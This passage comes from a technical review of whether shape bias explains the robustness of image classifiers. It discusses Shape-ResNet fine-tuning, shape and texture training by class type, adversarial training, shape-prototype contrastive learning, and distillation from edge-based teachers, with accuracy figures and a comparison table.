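Geirhos and colleagues attributed Shape-ResNet's improved accuracy and object detection to shape, but the last stage of its training used ordinary photographs and may have removed its preference for shape. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) report in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* that a ResNet-50 trained only on SIN chose shape in 81.4% of its decisions on cue-conflict images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, it chose texture in 79.7%, slightly more often than an ordinary ResNet-50 (77.8%).

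The fine-tuned network may not have been Shape-ResNet. Chen and colleagues say it was trained on SIN alone and then on ImageNet, whereas Shape-ResNet was trained on both datasets together before the final stage. The only checkpoint they identify is "model_A" from the SIN code page, which is apparently the network before fine-tuning. They may have fine-tuned model_A themselves, or used Shape-ResNet and described its training loosely.

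Shape-ResNet probably lost most of its preference for shape either way. In a later comparison by Kihara and colleagues, a ResNet-34 trained on SIN and ImageNet together had a shape-bias score of only 42.8%. More training on photographs alone would presumably lower that score further.

If Shape-ResNet did return to texture, a preference for shape can't explain its advantage over the ordinary network. Its detection score rose slightly during fine-tuning, when that preference should have been falling. The network may have kept useful shape features from the earlier training and used them when shape and texture agreed, as they do in photographs. The cue-conflict test would miss this because it measures which cue the network follows when the two disagree. But in that case the benefit would come from additional features, or from longer training, rather than from a bias towards shape.

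Chen and colleagues also compared each channel's activity with labelled regions of images to see what it responds to. The SIN network had more channels that matched colours and textures than an ordinary ResNet-50, and fewer that matched objects and parts. Fine-tuning reversed this. A high shape-bias score therefore didn't come with more detectors for whole objects. The labels are crude, however. In an AlexNet, switching off channels labelled as texture detectors also changed some shape-based answers.

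### Classes and corruptions for which shape is less useful

Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *Shape-biased CNNs are Not Always Superior in Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, asked when shape is the better cue. They selected 64 animal and 64 artifact classes from ImageNet and made shape and texture versions of the images. The shape versions were edge maps or maps of the less repetitive parts of a photograph. They made the texture versions by cutting photographs into small patches and shuffling the patches.

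Separate ResNet-50s were trained and tested on either shape images or texture images, and accuracy was higher with texture for animals but with shape for artifacts. Accuracy on animals was 69% with shape and 74% with texture, and accuracy on artifacts was 71% with shape and 62% with texture. When the researchers added corruptions, accuracy on animals fell to 25% with shape and 28% with texture, and accuracy on artifacts fell to 34% and 19%. As with other tests that suppress a cue, the comparison depends on how much information each alteration leaves. But the same alterations favoured different cues for the two groups, so their strength can't be the whole explanation.

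This suggests using real renditions to test the shape explanation. If augmentation helps by increasing shape use, it should help more with drawings of chairs and cups than with drawings of cats and dogs. An average over all the classes in ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch would hide such a difference.

Qiu and colleagues next trained one network with half of its photographs replaced by shape images and another with half replaced by texture images. The shape network averaged 45.6% on corrupted photographs and the texture network 41.3%, but the texture network did better on all four kinds of blur and on elastic distortion, which bends the image. The comparison doesn't include a network trained only on photographs, so it doesn't establish that the shape images improved robustness.

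Qiu and colleagues repeated the experiment with two halves of AugMix. They trained one network with operations that change colours, such as posterizing, and the other with operations that move or tilt the image. The first network had the higher average accuracy, 58.1% to 55.4%, but the second did better on motion blur, 66.9% to 50.9%. They attributed a similar pattern in their first experiment partly to the distance between the corrupted images and the training images. This coverage explanation agrees with Mintun and colleagues' finding that overlaid shifted copies of a photograph resemble blur.

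Qiu and colleagues also developed STAR, a method that learns how much weight to give shape and texture features for each image. They report that it outperforms other popular augmentations on several tests, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Because STAR uses both cues, these results support combining them rather than relying on shape.

### Raising shape use without stylized images

Better evidence for the shape explanation would come from increasing shape use without adding new styles, as Wang and colleagues tried to do with their penalty on local predictions.

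Other methods change the network instead of the images. *Informative Dropout for Robust Representation Learning* (2020) reduces a network's use of repetitive local patterns, which are mostly texture. Qiu and colleagues report that this improved performance on corrupted and adversarially perturbed images. *Emergence of Shape Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks through Activation Sparsity* (2023) raises shape bias by keeping only some of a network's activations. The paper defines robustness as resistance to misleading textures in cue-conflict images, which is almost the same as a high shape-bias score.

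Adversarial training adds no styles, but Chen and colleagues found that it also increased the share of shape decisions, from 22% to 70% for a ResNet-50, with similar results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. They then tested altered versions of photographs that both the ordinary and the adversarial ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The adversarial network was more accurate on images reduced to black and white (53.9% versus 17.0%) and on silhouettes (22.3% versus 4.0%), although it had not trained on either. On the ImageNet-C corruptions, its accuracy was lower than the ordinary network's (48.8% versus 56.9%).

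These gains on images without texture are large, but they are not consistent across studies. Kihara and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 adversarially and tested it on the full validation set. Accuracy fell from 41.4% to 29.8% on black-and-white images and stayed at 3.3% on silhouettes. The results may differ because of the choice of photographs, the type of attack or how the researchers made the images. Adversarial training also made a ResNet-50 worse on ImageNet-R in Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, although Taori and colleagues found one adversarially trained model that improved.

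### Learning shapes before classes

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptual Inductive Bias Is What You Need Before Contrastive Learning*, used silhouettes to train a ResNet-18 without labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar embeddings to different versions of the same photograph. Li and colleagues added a step that groups the embeddings of the objects' silhouettes and takes the centre of each group as a shape prototype. The network then learns to bring the embedding *v* of each photograph close to the prototype *s*ₚ of its own group *p* and away from the others:

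loss = −log [exp(*v* · *s*ₚ / φₚ) / Σⱼ exp(*v* · *s*ⱼ / φⱼ)]

The number φ reflects how tightly packed each group is. Photographs of different animals may share a prototype if their outlines are similar.

This was the only method compared that had a shape-bias score above 50%. Its average accuracy was also significantly higher than the baselines' on the 17 altered datasets that Golpayegani and colleagues used. On ordinary photographs, it was more accurate than the corresponding method without silhouettes after 100 epochs (70.2% vs. 62.1%), but less accurate after 400 (71.8% vs. 74.0%). Li and colleagues found that grouping by outline eventually pulled the embeddings away from the real classes. Using prototypes for 100 epochs and then switching to ordinary contrastive learning gave the highest accuracy, 78.0%.

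The average over 17 datasets is encouraging for the shape explanation but is weak evidence about renditions. Most of the datasets contain noise, blur or similar degradations, one contains the cue-conflict images, and another contains silhouettes, which this network had seen in training. A gain on real sketches would be more informative.

### Learning from an edge-based teacher

Kihara and colleagues report such a gain from distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). The teacher had been trained on event-camera recordings of the ImageNet photographs. They also used a second teacher, trained on Canny edge maps. In both cases the student was a ResNet-34 that trained on ordinary photographs with conventional augmentation and never saw the recordings or edge maps.

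The student's training objective combined the correct labels with the teacher's predictions:

loss = 0.8 · classification loss + 1.8 · KL(teacher ‖ student)

The second term penalises the student for assigning different probabilities from the teacher's. For a photograph of an orange, for example, a teacher whose input lacks colour might give similar probabilities to "orange" and "lemon". The student then learns to treat the two as similar, even though its own input includes colour.

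The table compares these students with networks trained in other ways. The first row is an ordinary ResNet-34, and the next two are controls whose teachers were trained on colour and greyscale photographs.

| Training | ImageNet (%) | Shape-bias score (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.9 | 21.2 | 23.7 |
| Teacher trained on colour photographs | 74.7 | 21.4 | 24.4 |
| Teacher trained on greyscale photographs | 74.6 | 25.1 | 25.6 |
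| Teacher trained on Canny edges | 71.1 | 27.0 | 27.9 |
| Teacher trained on event recordings | 69.7 | 37.5 | 28.1 |
| SIN and ImageNet | 72.2 | 42.8 | 30.8 |
| Adversarial training | 66.0 | 57.2 | 21.3 |

The event-camera teacher raised accuracy on sketches by 4.4 points, about three fifths of the 7.1-point gain from stylized training, while accuracy on photographs fell by 4.2 points. The Canny teacher raised sketch accuracy by 4.2 points. A teacher trained on colour photographs raised it by only 0.7 points, so distillation itself explains little of the improvement.

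The coverage explanation does not predict these gains, because the event-camera student saw no new kind of image; its training changed only the predictions it had to make for photographs. The experiment therefore comes close to testing the effect of increasing shape use alone. The student's shape-bias score rose about three quarters as much as the stylized network's, so a gain on sketches three fifths as large as that network's is fairly near what the shape explanation predicts.

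Reduced reliance on colour could explain some of the gain, since ImageNet-Sketch is black and white and neither edge-based teacher received colour, but the greyscale control suggests that it doesn't explain all of it. The student in that control, trained partly on grey images, reached 69.5% on greyscale photographs, compared with 64.6% for the event-camera student, but gained only 1.9 points on sketches.

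The shape-bias score poorly predicts which networks improved. The Canny student had a much lower score than the event-camera student but did almost as well on sketches. Adversarial training produced the highest score in the table and the lowest accuracy on sketches, although its lower accuracy on photographs probably contributed. Both edge-based students may have learned to use contours better in a way that cue-conflict images measure badly.

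Kihara and colleagues trained another contour-based teacher on the differences between two slightly shifted copies of a photograph, which are largest along the edges of objects. Its student's accuracy on sketches was 20.5%, below that of the ordinary network. With a longer and stronger training recipe, the benefit from the event-camera teacher shrank to 2.0 points on sketches, with a loss of 5.1 points on photographs. The main comparison used one random seed for each network, so its smaller differences are uncertain.

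ImageNet-Sketch was the only set of real renditions in this comparison, and edges should help more with sketches than with other renditions. The event-camera student's accuracy on silhouettes rose only from 3.3% to 5.4%, and stylized training also reached 5.4%. Since silhouettes lack inner contours, the student's better results on sketches probably come more from those contours and other local shapes than from recognising whole outlines.
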